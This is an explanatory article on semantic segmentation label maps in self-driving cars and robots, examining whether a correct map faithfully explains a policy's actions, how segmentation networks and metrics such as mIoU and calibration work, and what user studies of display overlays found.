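# Semantic segmentation as an interpretable intermediate representation for robots and self-driving cars

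## What a label map is and how a robot can use one

Semantic segmentation is a computer vision task in which a program gives every pixel of an image a class, such as road, pavement, vehicle or pedestrian. The result is a label map, a grid the size of the image with a class in each cell. On a screen, each class usually has its own colour, so a street appears as flat patches with clean outlines. The pixels of one class, or of one object, form a mask.

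*Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (Hurtado and Valada, 2024) compares semantic segmentation with related tasks. Image classification names what a picture contains, and object detection adds a box around each object. Semantic segmentation covers the whole picture, including the background, and gives shape as well as position. It does not separate adjacent objects of the same class, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder become a single patch of "pedestrian". Instance segmentation separates individual objects, and panoptic segmentation combines this with class labels for everything else. Robots use these labels to navigate, map their surroundings and handle objects, in applications including driving, household service and surgery.

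Because a person can read a label map at a glance, engineers are tempted to use it to explain what the robot does as well. Suppose a car nears a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb, facing the road. A neural network produces a label map from the car's camera image, and a screen in the test vehicle shows the road in one colour, the pavement in another, and the pedestrian, correctly labelled, in a third. How much can an engineer in the passenger seat learn from the screen about whether the car will brake and, if it does, why?

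### A correct map and a faithful map

Anyone can check whether the label map on the screen is correct by comparing it with the view through the windscreen. The engineer needs to know whether the map is faithful, which means that it shows what the car's action depends on. Looking at the street can't establish this, because faithfulness is a relation between the map and the action.

When the car slows down, the driving software may be responding to the pedestrian, to the brake lights of a car ahead, or to the white stripes, in which case it would slow at every crossing whether or not anyone is there. The label map looks the same in all these cases. An engineer who concludes from the map that the car braked for the pedestrian will expect it to stop for someone who steps out fifty metres further on, where there are no stripes and no car ahead, and may be badly wrong.

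Tests of released driving systems give some reason to take this worry seriously. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) painted pedestrians out of street images, and the paths that six driving systems planned barely changed. A separate detector had found the pedestrian in every original image, so a pedestrian can be plainly recognisable and still have almost no effect on the plan. The detector was not part of the driving systems, so the result does not show that their own internal picture of the street was correct.

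A label map can also, in principle, explain a car's behavior even when the map is inaccurate. If a network labels a shadow as a pedestrian and the car brakes because of that label, the map shows why the car braked. Someone repairing the car would find it more useful than an accurate map that has no effect on the brakes.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Its example is a model with an extra component that learned to write explanations from ones written by people. These explanations will tend to be convincing, but they are not guaranteed to describe the model's reasoning. A correct label map is plausible because it accurately describes the street, which probably makes it easier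 to mistake for a faithful explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because if they already understood the model they would not need an explanation. Labels supplied by people cannot measure faithfulness either, since they record the right answer and not how the model works. Mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual accuracy score for segmentation, compares a map with such labels, so a high score is evidence only that the map is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and may hold for some inputs and not for others. A driving system's map could be a good guide to its behaviour around pedestrians and a poor one to its behaviour at traffic lights.

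Writing on explainable driving sometimes fails to separate claims about the label map from claims about the car's decisions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) sensibly observe that engineers need more informative explanations than lay users because they have to debug the car. Yet they also credit a segmentation network with helping people to understand "the rationale for the decisions of a self-driving vehicle", and the results they cite for it are accuracy scores on a standard set of street images. Those scores measure the accuracy of the map, but supporting the claim about rationale would require evidence about the car's decisions.

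### Policies and how they learn

A robot's policy is the part of its software that turns observations into actions or a planned path. Many experiments on driving policies run in CARLA, an open-source simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). At each time step, the policy receives an observation, which may include camera images, speed and a GPS reading. Some policies return steering, throttle and brake commands, while others return waypoints, which are positions the car should pass through, and a separate controller steers the car towards them.

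CARLA is useful for studying label maps because the simulator has a record of what every object in its streets is, so it can supply a perfect label map as well as ordinary camera images. In the first version, the map had 12 classes, including pedestrian. Researchers can give a policy the perfect map to separate failures of perception from failures of action. They can also change the weather or the number of pedestrians, and stage events that nobody would stage on a real road, such as a child running out in front of the car.

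Policies learn to act in two main ways. In imitation learning, the policy learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to produce an action close to the expert's for each recorded observation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one such policy on about 14 hours of human driving. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns without recordings, by trial and error from a numerical reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a policy this way, using a reward that rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and any overlap with the pavement or the opposite lane. It trained for 10 million steps, equivalent to roughly 12 days of non-stop driving.

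Both procedures score the policy's actions, not which features of the scene led to them. If most recordings with a pedestrian at the kerb also have stripes on the road, a policy that brakes for stripes will fit the data nearly as well as one that brakes for people. Training alone therefore gives the engineer little reason to assume that the policy responds to the same features a person would.

A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, with defined outputs passed from one to the next. An end-to-end system learns the whole task, from sensor data to driving output. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that people commonly see interpretability as a major weakness of the end-to-end approach. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the usual argument for modular systems, which is that engineers can trace an error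 to a particular part. However, errors in one module also affect the modules after it, so if the perception module misreads a traffic light, the planner produces a bad path.

The distinction between modular and end-to-end systems has blurred, however. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many systems now called end-to-end keep structured representations of the scene inside them, and that designers can train a system as a whole while keeping explicit interfaces between its parts. So one has to check how a system's parts are connected, not just whether it is called "modular" or "end-to-end", to know whether its label map affects its actions.

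Such systems often contain a bird's-eye-view map, a label map drawn as if seen from above the vehicle. It can combine several camera views into one grid, and it places lanes and people in coordinates close to those the car uses to plan its path. The pedestrian in the street scene, who appears as a tall outline in the camera view, becomes a small patch about a metre from the edge of the lane. A newer type of policy, the vision-language-action model (VLA), starts from a network pretrained on images and text. It produces actions from images and an instruction, such as "turn left at the crossing" or, for a robot arm, "put the cup on the shelf".

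### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores a policy's plans on recorded data. Suppose the street scene comes from a log in which a human driver slowed for the pedestrian. The test gives the policy the logged frames and measures how far its plan is from the driver's path. This is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but Guan and colleagues list several weaknesses. The policy never has to recover from its own mistakes, and a safe plan scores worse if it differs from the driver's. A policy may also score well by relying on the car's own motion. The logged car is already slowing, so a plan that continues the slowdown will match the driver's without using the camera images.

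In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the policy controls the car, so each action changes what the camera shows next. A small steering error can take the car into positions that the training data hardly covered, where errors may compound. Closed-loop results can therefore differ from open-loop scores. They are more direct evidence of whether the car drives safely, but they depend on how realistic the simulator is.

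Neither kind of test establishes faithfulness when used in the ordinary way. A car that stops at every crossing passes the closed-loop version of the street scene without harming the pedestrian, but the engineer still doesn't know whether it would have stopped for the same person elsewhere. To find out, the engineer needs to make a deliberate change, called an intervention, such as removing the pedestrian, and compare the car's actions before and after.

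### Three connections between the map and the policy

Some facts about faithfulness follow, without any experiment, from where the label map sits in the system in relation to the action. Let x be the camera image, S the segmentation network, π the policy and a the action.

**Sole input.** The label map is the only visual information the policy receives:

image → segmentation network → label map → policy → action, or a = π(S(x))

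*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how to build such a system. The researchers first train the segmentation network on images with class labels. They then run it on a second set of images, each paired with an expert's driving command, and replace each image with its label map. Finally, they train the policy on the pairs of map and command. On the road, the two trained networks run one after the other.

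This design guarantees that two images with the same label map lead to the same action, if other inputs such as speed are equal. The colour of the pedestrian's coat can affect the action only if it changes the map. If the map is the same as it would be with the kerb empty, nothing the camera recorded of the pedestrian can make the car brake.

The guarantee means that the policy cannot use information that is absent from the map, but it does not establish which parts of the map the policy uses. A policy that ignores every pedestrian pixel still satisfies it. The shapes of the masks may also convey information that the class names do not express, a problem known as leakage. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs checking, and their warning applies here too.

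What a label map shows also depends on its list of classes. In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018) built a sole-input system whose map has two classes, road and not road. They describe the map as easy to analyse and interpret, which is fair for the course of the road but not for pedestrians. The map labels a person at the kerb "not road", like the pavement, and the person changes it only where their outline hides part of the road. Nobody could therefore use this map to explain why a car stopped for someone standing on the pavement. The policy also wasn't trained to brake for people, because the researchers collected its training data in a simulator without other vehicles or pedestrians.

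**Added input.** The policy receives the label map and the camera image together:

image + label map → policy → action, or a = π(x, S(x))

*Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (2019) compares policies of this kind with policies that receive only the image. The first group receives the image plus label maps, depth maps and optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel between frames).

When the policy receives both the image x and the label map S(x), the design guarantees only that the map was available. The segmentation network computes the map from the image, so the action a = π(x, S(x)) is still a function of the image, and the policy could in principle learn to ignore the map. (A perfect map from a simulator is an exception, because it can contain facts that the image does not reveal.) For example, the map may show a pedestrian while the policy reacts to brake lights in the image.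 The policy may also brake for a pedestrian missing from the map, having detected the person in the raw pixels. Only testing can show whether the trained policy relies on the map heavily or hardly at all.

**Side output.** The system decodes the label map from the policy's internal features, the numbers that its early layers compute from the image, and it does not compute the action from the map. If E is the part that computes the features h, and D is the part that decodes the map, then

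h = E(x), a = π(h), label map = D(h)

An engineer could delete D from the finished car without changing any of its actions. If D's only input is h, a correct pedestrian mask means that h held enough information to locate the pedestrian and that this information was available to the policy. The mask does not show whether the policy used the information.

The map can still shape the policy during training. Designers often add segmentation as an auxiliary task, so the network learns to reduce its labelling errors as well as its driving errors. Guan and colleagues explain in their survey that such tasks give the network a denser training signal than the final path alone. They also distinguish auxiliary losses, used only in training, from auxiliary outputs that stay visible when the system runs. This distinction is helpful for debugging, but the system may not use a visible output to choose its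 action, and they caution that correct intermediate results do not guarantee a safe final action.

Claims about interpretability are loosest for this connection. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) says in its review of earlier work that auxiliary tasks such as semantic segmentation improve interpretability and robustness. A decoded map does let a person see some of what the features contain. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) has a stricter aim, which is for explanations of driving to be based on the system's internal state and to represent causal relations between its input and its behaviour. A side output meets the first requirement, but someone has to test whether it meets the second.

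Real systems do not always fit one type of connection. The modular driver that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built for CARLA resembles a sole-input design, but its planner also relies on a second network that does not work from the label map. The segmentation network sorts pixels into five classes, from which the system derives a mask of obstacles. The planner then uses hand-written rules to switch between states such as "road-following" and "hazard-stop". An engineer can read those rules, which is a considerable advantage over a learned policy. The second network classifies the scene as intersection or no intersection. If the car changes its behaviour as it reaches an intersection, the cause may lie in that network, and the engineer will not find it in the label map.

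## How networks produce label maps and what the maps leave out

A trained network produces the label map, and the network's design limits what the map can show. In the street scene, a pixel on the sleeve of the pedestrian at the kerb is nearly the same dark grey as the tarmac. Its three colour values alone don't distinguish a coat from a road, so the network has to use the surrounding pixels to label it.

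### From pixels to a coarse grid

Before deep learning, engineers chose by hand which properties of the surroundings to use. Hurtado and Valada list pixel colour, surface orientation and height relative to the camera among them. A convolutional network learns useful properties from examples instead. Its basic operation, convolution, slides a small grid of weights across the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath it and adds up the products. If x is the input, w the weights and s the stride (the step from one position to the next), the output at row i and column j is

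y(i, j) = Σ w(m, n) · x(si + m, sj + n)

where the sum runs over the rows m and columns n of the weight grid. The same weights apply at every position, so a grid that responds to the edge of a sleeve on the left of the image also responds to one on the right. Each layer has many such grids, and a simple function between layers, often one that sets negative values to zero, lets the network compute more than weighted sums.

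Pooling layers shrink the output of earlier layers, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Each round of pooling leaves fewer positions, and each position depends on a larger area of the original image, called its receptive field. Hurtado and Valada explain that early layers encode appearance and location, while later layers encode context and meaning.

Image classification networks already gave one answer for a whole picture. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) showed how to adapt them to give an answer for every region. Classifiers of the time ended in "fully connected" layers, which discard spatial coordinates. Such a layer is equivalent to a convolution whose weight grid covers its entire input. With these layers rewritten as convolutions, a classifier accepts an image of any size and returns a grid of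 class scores. On a 500 by 500 pixel image, the converted version of a classifier named AlexNet produced a 10 by 10 grid in 22 milliseconds, more than five times faster than running the original on each patch separately.

The grid is coarse. In the version that Long and colleagues built from VGG, a deeper classifier, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart. A camera image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels would give a grid of 64 by 32 cells. If the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 120 tall in that image, they fill a strip about one cell wide and four high. The sleeve pixel shares its cell with about a thousand others, some of which belong to the pavement. But the cell's receptive field is 404 pixels across, so its scores can depend on the pedestrian's whole body, the kerb and much of the crossing.

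### Recovering the outline

To get a label for every pixel, the network has to enlarge the grid again. Bilinear interpolation computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. A transposed convolution, also called deconvolution, spreads each old value over a patch of the output, using weights the network can learn. Neither method restores detail lost in the coarse grid, and Long and colleagues found the enlarged output "dissatisfyingly coarse".

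They improved it with skip connections, which carry information from earlier layers past the later ones. Their network also computes class scores from two earlier layers, whose positions are 16 and 8 pixels apart, and adds them to the enlarged coarse scores. On validation images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, adding the 16-pixel layer raised mIoU from 59.4% to 62.4%, and adding the 8-pixel layer as well raised it to 62.7%. Predictions from the 16-pixel layer alone were poor. They write that "global information resolves what while local information resolves where". For the sleeve pixel, the deep layers supply most of the evidence that a person is there, and the shallower ones help to place the edge of the coat. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, the journal version (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016), reports a score of 67.2% on the PASCAL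 VOC 2012 test, up from 62.2%.

Later designs did more of the processing in the decoder. In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder shrinks the image into features and the decoder expands them back to full size. Hurtado and Valada describe two influential versions, SegNet and U-Net. When SegNet's encoder keeps the largest value in a block, it also stores where in the block that value was. The decoder puts the value back in the same place and fills the gaps with further convolutions. U-Net passes the encoder's features themselves to the decoder layer of matching resolution. This gives the decoder much more local detail than stored positions could, but the network has to keep all those features in memory.

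### Scores, training and mIoU

At the end of all this, the network has a score for each class at each pixel. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

Here c is one class, and the sum runs over every class k on the list. Suppose the sleeve pixel scores 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.6 for cyclist and 0.5 for pavement, and all other classes score low enough to ignore. The probabilities are then about 53%, 35% and 12%. The label map keeps the class with the highest probability, so the pixel gets the colour for pedestrian.

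The network learns from images in which people have labelled the pixels. The cross-entropy loss for each pixel is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct class, y. The sleeve pixel's loss is 0.64, and it would fall to 0.01 if the network gave "pedestrian" a probability of 99%. Training adds up or averages the loss over all pixels and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Every pixel counts equally unless designers give some classes extra weight. Our pedestrian covers at most 4,800 of about 2.1 million pixels, or 0.2% of the image, so the network can achieve a low loss on this image while labelling the person badly. Long and colleagues found extra weights unnecessary on PASCAL VOC, where about three quarters of the pixels are background, but the classes are far more imbalanced in a street image with one small pedestrian.

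To score the finished maps, Long and colleagues use mIoU, which they define as

mIoU = (1/C) Σ n(i, i) / (t(i) + Σ n(j, i) − n(i, i))

where C is the number of classes, n(i, j) is the number of pixels of class i that the network labelled as class j, and t(i) is the total number of pixels of class i. The outer sum runs over the classes i, and the inner one over j. Each fraction is an overlap divided by a union. If 4,000 pixels are pedestrian, the network labels 4,000 as pedestrian and 3,000 are in both sets, the union is 5,000 and the class scores 60%. This is much stricter than counting correct pixels. The network that scored 62.7% had labelled 90.3% of the pixels correctly.

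mIoU still has blind spots that matter for a car. Researchers usually add up the pixel counts over a whole test set before dividing. Imagine a test set with two pedestrians, a near one of 40,000 pixels and a distant one of 400. A network that labels the near one perfectly and misses the other altogether scores 99% on the pedestrian class. Thin shapes suffer in a similar way. To see how much detail the score rewards, Long and colleagues shrank correct label maps and enlarged them again. Maps shrunk by a factor of 8 still scored 96.4%, and by a factor of 32, at which our pedestrian is about one cell wide, 86.1%. They concluded that mIoU is not a good measure of fine-scale accuracy. It is therefore weak evidence about a particular distant pedestrian, quite apart from whether a higher score leads to better driving.

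### Separate objects

If a second person joins the pedestrian at the kerb and one of them steps out, an engineer needs instance segmentation to tell which one. The classic network for this is Mask R-CNN, from 2017, which extends a family of two-stage object detectors. *Panoptic Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Xu, 2024) describes these detectors as first proposing regions that may contain an object, then classifying each region and correcting its box. Mask R-CNN adds a mask within each box, so two people in overlapping boxes can get separate masks, but a person the first stage misses gets none.

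Panoptic segmentation distinguishes countable "things", such as pedestrians and vehicles, from "stuff", such as road and sky. The sleeve pixel has two labels, a class and an object number, perhaps "pedestrian, number 2". The number only separates this person from others in the same frame, so the same person may be number 5 in the next frame unless the system also tracks objects over time.

### Labels from a text prompt

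All these networks choose from a list of classes fixed before training. Promptable models take a request along with the image. The best-known are Meta's Segment Anything models, whose first two generations accept points, boxes or rough masks. If a user clicks on a coat sleeve, the model may outline the sleeve, the coat or the whole person. The user then supplies the name for the outlined region.

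The third generation, introduced in Meta's *SAM 3* (2025), takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example image or both, and returns a mask and an identity for every matching object. Meta trained it on data with 4 million distinct concept labels, and reports that it doubles the accuracy of existing systems at this task on SA-Co, Meta's own benchmark. The most recent version, described in Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), tracks up to 16 objects in one pass, which raises its speed on video with a moderate number of objects from 16 to 32 frames per second on a single data-centre processor. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* (July 2026) presents the use of such models for assistive robots at the University of Pittsburgh.

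The mathematics of the label changes too. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) gives the output of SAM 3 for a prompt s at pixel x as

P(s, x) = σ(a(s, x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s, x)))

where a is the score for that prompt. The model also produces one score for the image as a whole, which indicates whether the concept is present anywhere. With softmax, the classes compete and the probabilities for a pixel must add up to 100%. With prompts, each phrase gets its own answer. The sleeve pixel may score 90% for "pedestrian" and 80% for "coat", which is perfectly sensible, or low for everything an engineer has typed. To combine such masks into a single label map, someone has to write a rule for overlaps, and the colours on the screen then depend on that rule as well as on the model.

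A map with a fixed list of classes assigns one to every pixel, but an empty patch on a prompted map may mean that the concept is absent, that the model missed it, or that nobody prompted for it. If the prompt is "person waiting to cross" and the model outlines the pedestrian, the engineer also can't tell from the mask whether the word "waiting" made any difference. The engineer could quickly check by trying "person walking away" and seeing whether the model returns the same outline.

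*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) argues that performance now depends on how well the model matches words with images, so skill in placing clicks and boxes no longer carries over. According to Meta, SAM 3 handles "a hardcover book" but does not support "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf", and without extra training it struggles with specialist terms such as "platelet". For longer requests, Meta connects SAM 3 to a language model that proposes short phrases, examines the returned masks and tries again until they are satisfactory. The result may well be more accurate, but the final mask then comes from a phrase the user did not type.

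### What the classes leave out

If a mattress falls off a van and lands in front of the crossing, a network with a fixed list of classes may have no class for it. Softmax still divides 100% of the probability among the classes the network does have, so the mattress is labelled as vehicle, pavement or even road. Long and colleagues show a similar error by their own network, which labelled the lifejackets in a boat as people, giving them the same colour on the map as real people.

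Benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test for this problem using street images that contain objects outside the usual driving classes. The system under test scores each pixel by how unfamiliar it is. The simplest score, one minus the highest softmax probability, can be misleading. The sleeve pixel, with a top probability of 53%, scores 0.47 even though pedestrians are on the class list, while a mattress that the network confidently labels as a vehicle may score close to zero.

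One common measure on these benchmarks is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Even at a rate of 5%, a model would wrongly flag about 100,000 pixels in a two-megapixel image. Those pixels could form a harmless fringe along object borders or a large false obstacle in the lane, and the measure does not distinguish between them. A promptable model can find a mattress if someone types "mattress", but the engineer would have to think of it beforehand.

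Even when the classes are right, the map omits much of what a driver would want to know about the objects, including how far away they are. Li and Xu note that a single camera cannot measure depth directly, and the label map also discards the shading and texture that another network might use to estimate it. A mask 120 pixels tall could be a 1.8-metre adult 20 metres away or a 0.9-metre toddler 10 metres away. The point where the feet meet the ground helps distinguish the two if the road is flat and the feet are visible. A bird's-eye-view map gives positions, but only because an earlier part of the system has already estimated or measured them.

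A label map of a single frame doesn't show speed or direction. A pedestrian's mask may be the same whether the person is standing still or stepping forward. A sequence of maps shows some motion, most clearly sideways across the image. Maps also usually omit material and condition, since "road" covers dry tarmac, ice and a deep puddle. For a robot arm, the class "cup" doesn't distinguish paper from porcelain or full from empty.

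Intent is even further from what the classes describe. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) wanted to show car passengers whether each pedestrian was about to cross. Segmentation could not provide this, so they used a separate network to estimate each pedestrian's intention and drew a coloured circle above the person's head. The circle was dark blue for crossing, light blue for staying on the pavement, and yellow when the network had no clear answer. Some of the network's estimates were wrong. An engineer who sees only the pedestrian mask has to infer from the person's pose whether they are about to step out.

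Designers can add some of the information that label maps leave out. Long and colleagues trained one network to produce two maps at once, one with classes such as "bridge" and "mountain" and the other with the geometric labels horizontal, vertical and sky. It did as well on both tasks as two separate networks. But somebody has to decide in advance which property matters and collect labels for it.

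### The confidence behind a colour

The map also loses information that the network did compute, because it keeps only each pixel's top class and drops the probabilities. The sleeve pixel became "pedestrian" at 53%, with "cyclist" at 35%, while a pixel in the middle of the pedestrian's back might be "pedestrian" at 99%. Both have the same colour on the map. A system can pass the full probabilities on to a policy, which gives the policy more information but also makes leakage easier.

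In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) argue that the plain map already conveys uncertainty because passengers can see mistakes and flicker, and they deliberately left the flicker in their videos. They are partly right, since flicker is a useful warning that the top class keeps changing from frame to frame. But a pixel that stays at 53% for pedestrian does not flicker, and neither does one that gets the same wrong label with 99% confidence in every frame.

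Showing the probabilities would help only if they are calibrated, which means that they match how often the network is right. Of all the pixels that a calibrated network labels with 80% confidence, 80% have the correct label. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts pixels into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|

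where B is a group, |B| the number of pixels in it and N the total number of pixels.

Large, easy regions dominate the average, as they do in the training loss. Suppose 98% of the pixels in a test set are road, sky and buildings, which the network labels with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy. The other 2% are people, whom it labels with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6%, which looks very good even though the network is badly overconfident about people. An ECE for the pedestrian class alone would be far more useful to the engineer. Good calibration on ordinary streets also doesn't guarantee reliable confidence on the mattress, which belongs to none of the network's classes.

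Engineers can often reduce overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a method called temperature scaling. With a constant of 2, the sleeve pixel's probability for pedestrian drops from 53% to 44%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label map does not change. Two networks can therefore produce identical maps even if only one of them has sensible probabilities.

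### What people learn from an overlay

Carmakers and researchers show such displays to passengers. Colley and colleagues ran two online studies of them for their 2021 paper. In the first, 32 people watched five 50-second videos of a simulated automated ride. One video had no overlay. The other four coloured either road users alone or road users and signposts, and showed the result on a tablet in the car or on the windscreen. The simulator coloured every object without error. Average trust was 5.17 with the full windscreen overlay and 4.29 without any overlay, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). People also reported better situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on around the car.

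The second study replaced the simulator with phone footage of a ride through the German city of Ulm, and the perfect colours with the output of a real panoptic network. Forty-one people each watched the video with and without the overlay. Self-reported situation awareness rose from 16.6 without the overlay to 21.0 with it, but trust did not change (3.31 without, 3.32 with). One participant wrote that the overlay "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works". On average, though, people rated the car's ability to recognise objects higher when they could see the overlay, even though it flickered.

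That last result bears on faithfulness because the researchers had applied the segmentation to a finished recording, so the overlay had no influence on how the car drove. Participants still took it as information about the car's abilities, which is natural when a display appears to come from the car. Their ratings of its steering and of its braking and acceleration did not change significantly.

In 2022, Colley and colleagues used similar footage and assigned 216 people to one of eight versions, with or without the segmentation overlay, the predictions about other road users and the car's planned path. They came closer to the engineer's question by asking participants whether it was always clear what the car would do next. None of the displays had a significant effect on the answers. Trust was lower when the display included the planned path (3.11, against 3.54 without it), and people who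 saw the predictions thought the car recognised pedestrians less well than those who did not. The researchers had drawn the path by hand, so here too it did not come from a driving system.

They interpret the results as a sign of overtrust, because people rated the car at least as highly when they saw nothing of its workings. They also mention that people's trust may already have been about right. It is hard to tell which reading is correct from ratings alone, because the right level of trust depends on how reliable the system is, and the footage had no automated driver whose reliability anyone could measure.

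Other work supports the more modest claim that overlays help people follow the scene. In *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes*, Cohen, Borowsky and Lanir (2025) were interested in remote operators, for whom simplified video would need less bandwidth. In their two user studies, people often noticed hazards and kept track of the situation as well with only selected object types coloured in as with a realistic view, and sometimes better. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier research, that segmentation overlays improved situational awareness without changing trust.

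None of these experiments with overlays asked people to predict a car's next action and then checked the predictions against what the car did. A fairly simple way to do this would be to stop the video just before the crossing, ask whether the car will brake, and compare how often viewers with and without the overlay are right. The experiment would need footage from a real automated car and the label maps from that car's own software, preferably including some cases in which the car doesn't brake for a correctly labelled pedestrian.

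### Why the pixel got its label

A full explanation of the policy would still not explain why the segmentation network labelled the sleeve pixel "pedestrian". The class name is readable, but the network computes it with millions of weights, 134 million in the VGG version that Long and colleagues built. Each coarse position has a receptive field 404 pixels across, so the label may depend on the person's head and legs, or on the kerb and the white stripes beside them. If people in the training images mostly stand near crossings, stripes are useful evidence for "pedestrian", and the network may be slower to recognise a person on an empty stretch of road. So even with the map, the engineer still has to worry that the car brakes for stripes, because the segmentation network may rely on them.

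Some of what the network uses to label street images comes from earlier training on other photographs. Long and colleagues started from weights already trained to classify photographs, because training from scratch was not feasible for them. When they kept those weights fixed and retrained only the last layer, the network still reached 45.4% mIoU, against 59.4% when they adjusted every layer. The network had therefore learned much of what it needed to tell a person from a pavement before it trained on any label maps.

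*Where Can We Help?* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2021) presents a visual system that relates a segmentation network's errors on movable objects to the objects' position, size and surroundings. An engineer could use it to find, for example, that a network tends to miss small pedestrians at the edge of the image. Such patterns help engineers decide what training data to collect. But to learn whether the stripes in an image contributed to a particular pedestrian's label, an engineer would have to paint them out and run the network again.

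## Policies that see only the label map

In a sole-input system, the segmentation network can affect the car only through the label map it produces. An engineer viewing that map may not know why the network labelled a coat sleeve "pedestrian", but can see everything the policy receives from the camera, which neither of the other two connections allows.

### What the design guarantees

The formula a = π(S(x)) leaves out whatever reaches the policy from sources other than the camera. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, the policy also receives the car's speed v and a navigation command n, such as an instruction to turn left at the next intersection, so the full version is

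a = π(S(x), v, n)

Identical maps are therefore guaranteed to lead to identical actions when v and n are also the same. If a policy chooses its actions partly at random, the probabilities of those actions are the same. This is true of any π, whatever its size or training.

The guarantee is most useful for tracing a change in the car's behaviour back to a change in the map. Suppose the car brakes at the crossing on Monday and drives through on Tuesday, at the same speed and with the same command. The two maps must then differ, and whatever changed the car's behaviour is among the pixels that differ. The engineer can also rule out lit brake lights as the reason the car slowed if the map has a class for vehicles but none for lit brake lights, and the lights don't alter the vehicle's mask. The crossing's white stripes remain a possible cause if the map has a class for road markings. However,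 two maps recorded on different days will differ in thousands of pixels, mostly along outlines, so the guarantee narrows the search but doesn't identify which difference mattered.

This invariance applies only to the policy, not the whole system. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) makes a similar claim for a robot arm whose policy receives a geometric description of each object instead of an image. It calls this policy invariant "by construction" to lighting and camera position, but adds that both can still influence the policy through the part of the system that analyses the scene. The same is true of label maps. If low sun makes the segmentation network miss a pedestrian, the map changes and the car may not brake, though an engineer watching the map would see the pedestrian disappear from it.

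The policy also has to take the map itself as input. In *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Steering Angle Prediction*, Khan, Schön and Wenzel (2019) trained a network to compress each CARLA image into 64 numbers and to decode a 13-class label map from them. Their steering policy uses the 64 numbers, and the map is a side output. They argue that weather should not affect the policy, because the labels are the same in rain and sunshine. But two images with the same decoded map can have different numbers, and the policy may then steer differently.

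Speed and commands can strongly affect what a policy does. The truck that Müller and colleagues tested outdoors turned left because a person had flicked a switch on a remote control. The map showed a road on the left, but not the command to take it. Speed can also mislead a policy. In recordings of expert drivers, a car that is barely moving is usually not accelerating either, so a policy trained on them can learn to stay put once it has stopped. Our car might then remain at the crossing because its speed is zero, long after the pedestrian has gone. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* counters this with an extra training task in which the network predicts the car's speed from the map.

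Even with speed and command fixed, a policy can ignore the pedestrian's mask, for example by using only the bottom rows of the map, which show the area just in front of the bonnet.

### From the simulator to a real robot

The main purpose of the early systems was to train policies in simulators and run them on real machines. Simulated images have unrealistic textures and lighting, so a policy trained on them often fails with a real camera. However, a label map of a simulated corridor looks much like a label map of a real one.

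In *Virtual-to-Real*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a small robot's policy on label maps of 84 by 84 pixels drawn by the simulator. At each step the robot could go forward, turn left or turn right. For the real robot, they swapped in label maps from a segmentation network trained on photographs and left the policy unchanged. They compared it with policies that received depth maps, colour images with randomly varied textures, or features from a network pretrained on photographs. In a simple real corridor, the label-map policies did about as well as in simulation, while the others did worse. When the task was to follow a person through real corridors, every comparison policy failed. The two that used colour images treated the person as an obstacle and steered away.

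The most direct evidence on faithfulness comes from a test that Hong and colleagues used to demonstrate the system's flexibility. They picked a different object, such as a chair, and gave its pixels the label "target". With no further training, the real robot successfully chased the new target in 80% of ten attempts when it received one map at a time, and in 90% when it received the latest four. A chair differs from a person in both size and shape, so the policy must depend heavily on the label. Relabelling an object after training gives much better evidence of what the policy uses than more successful chases after people would. Hong and colleagues also suggest that swapping the labels for road and pavement would make a robot that drives on roads drive on pavements instead, which follows if the policy relies on the labels.

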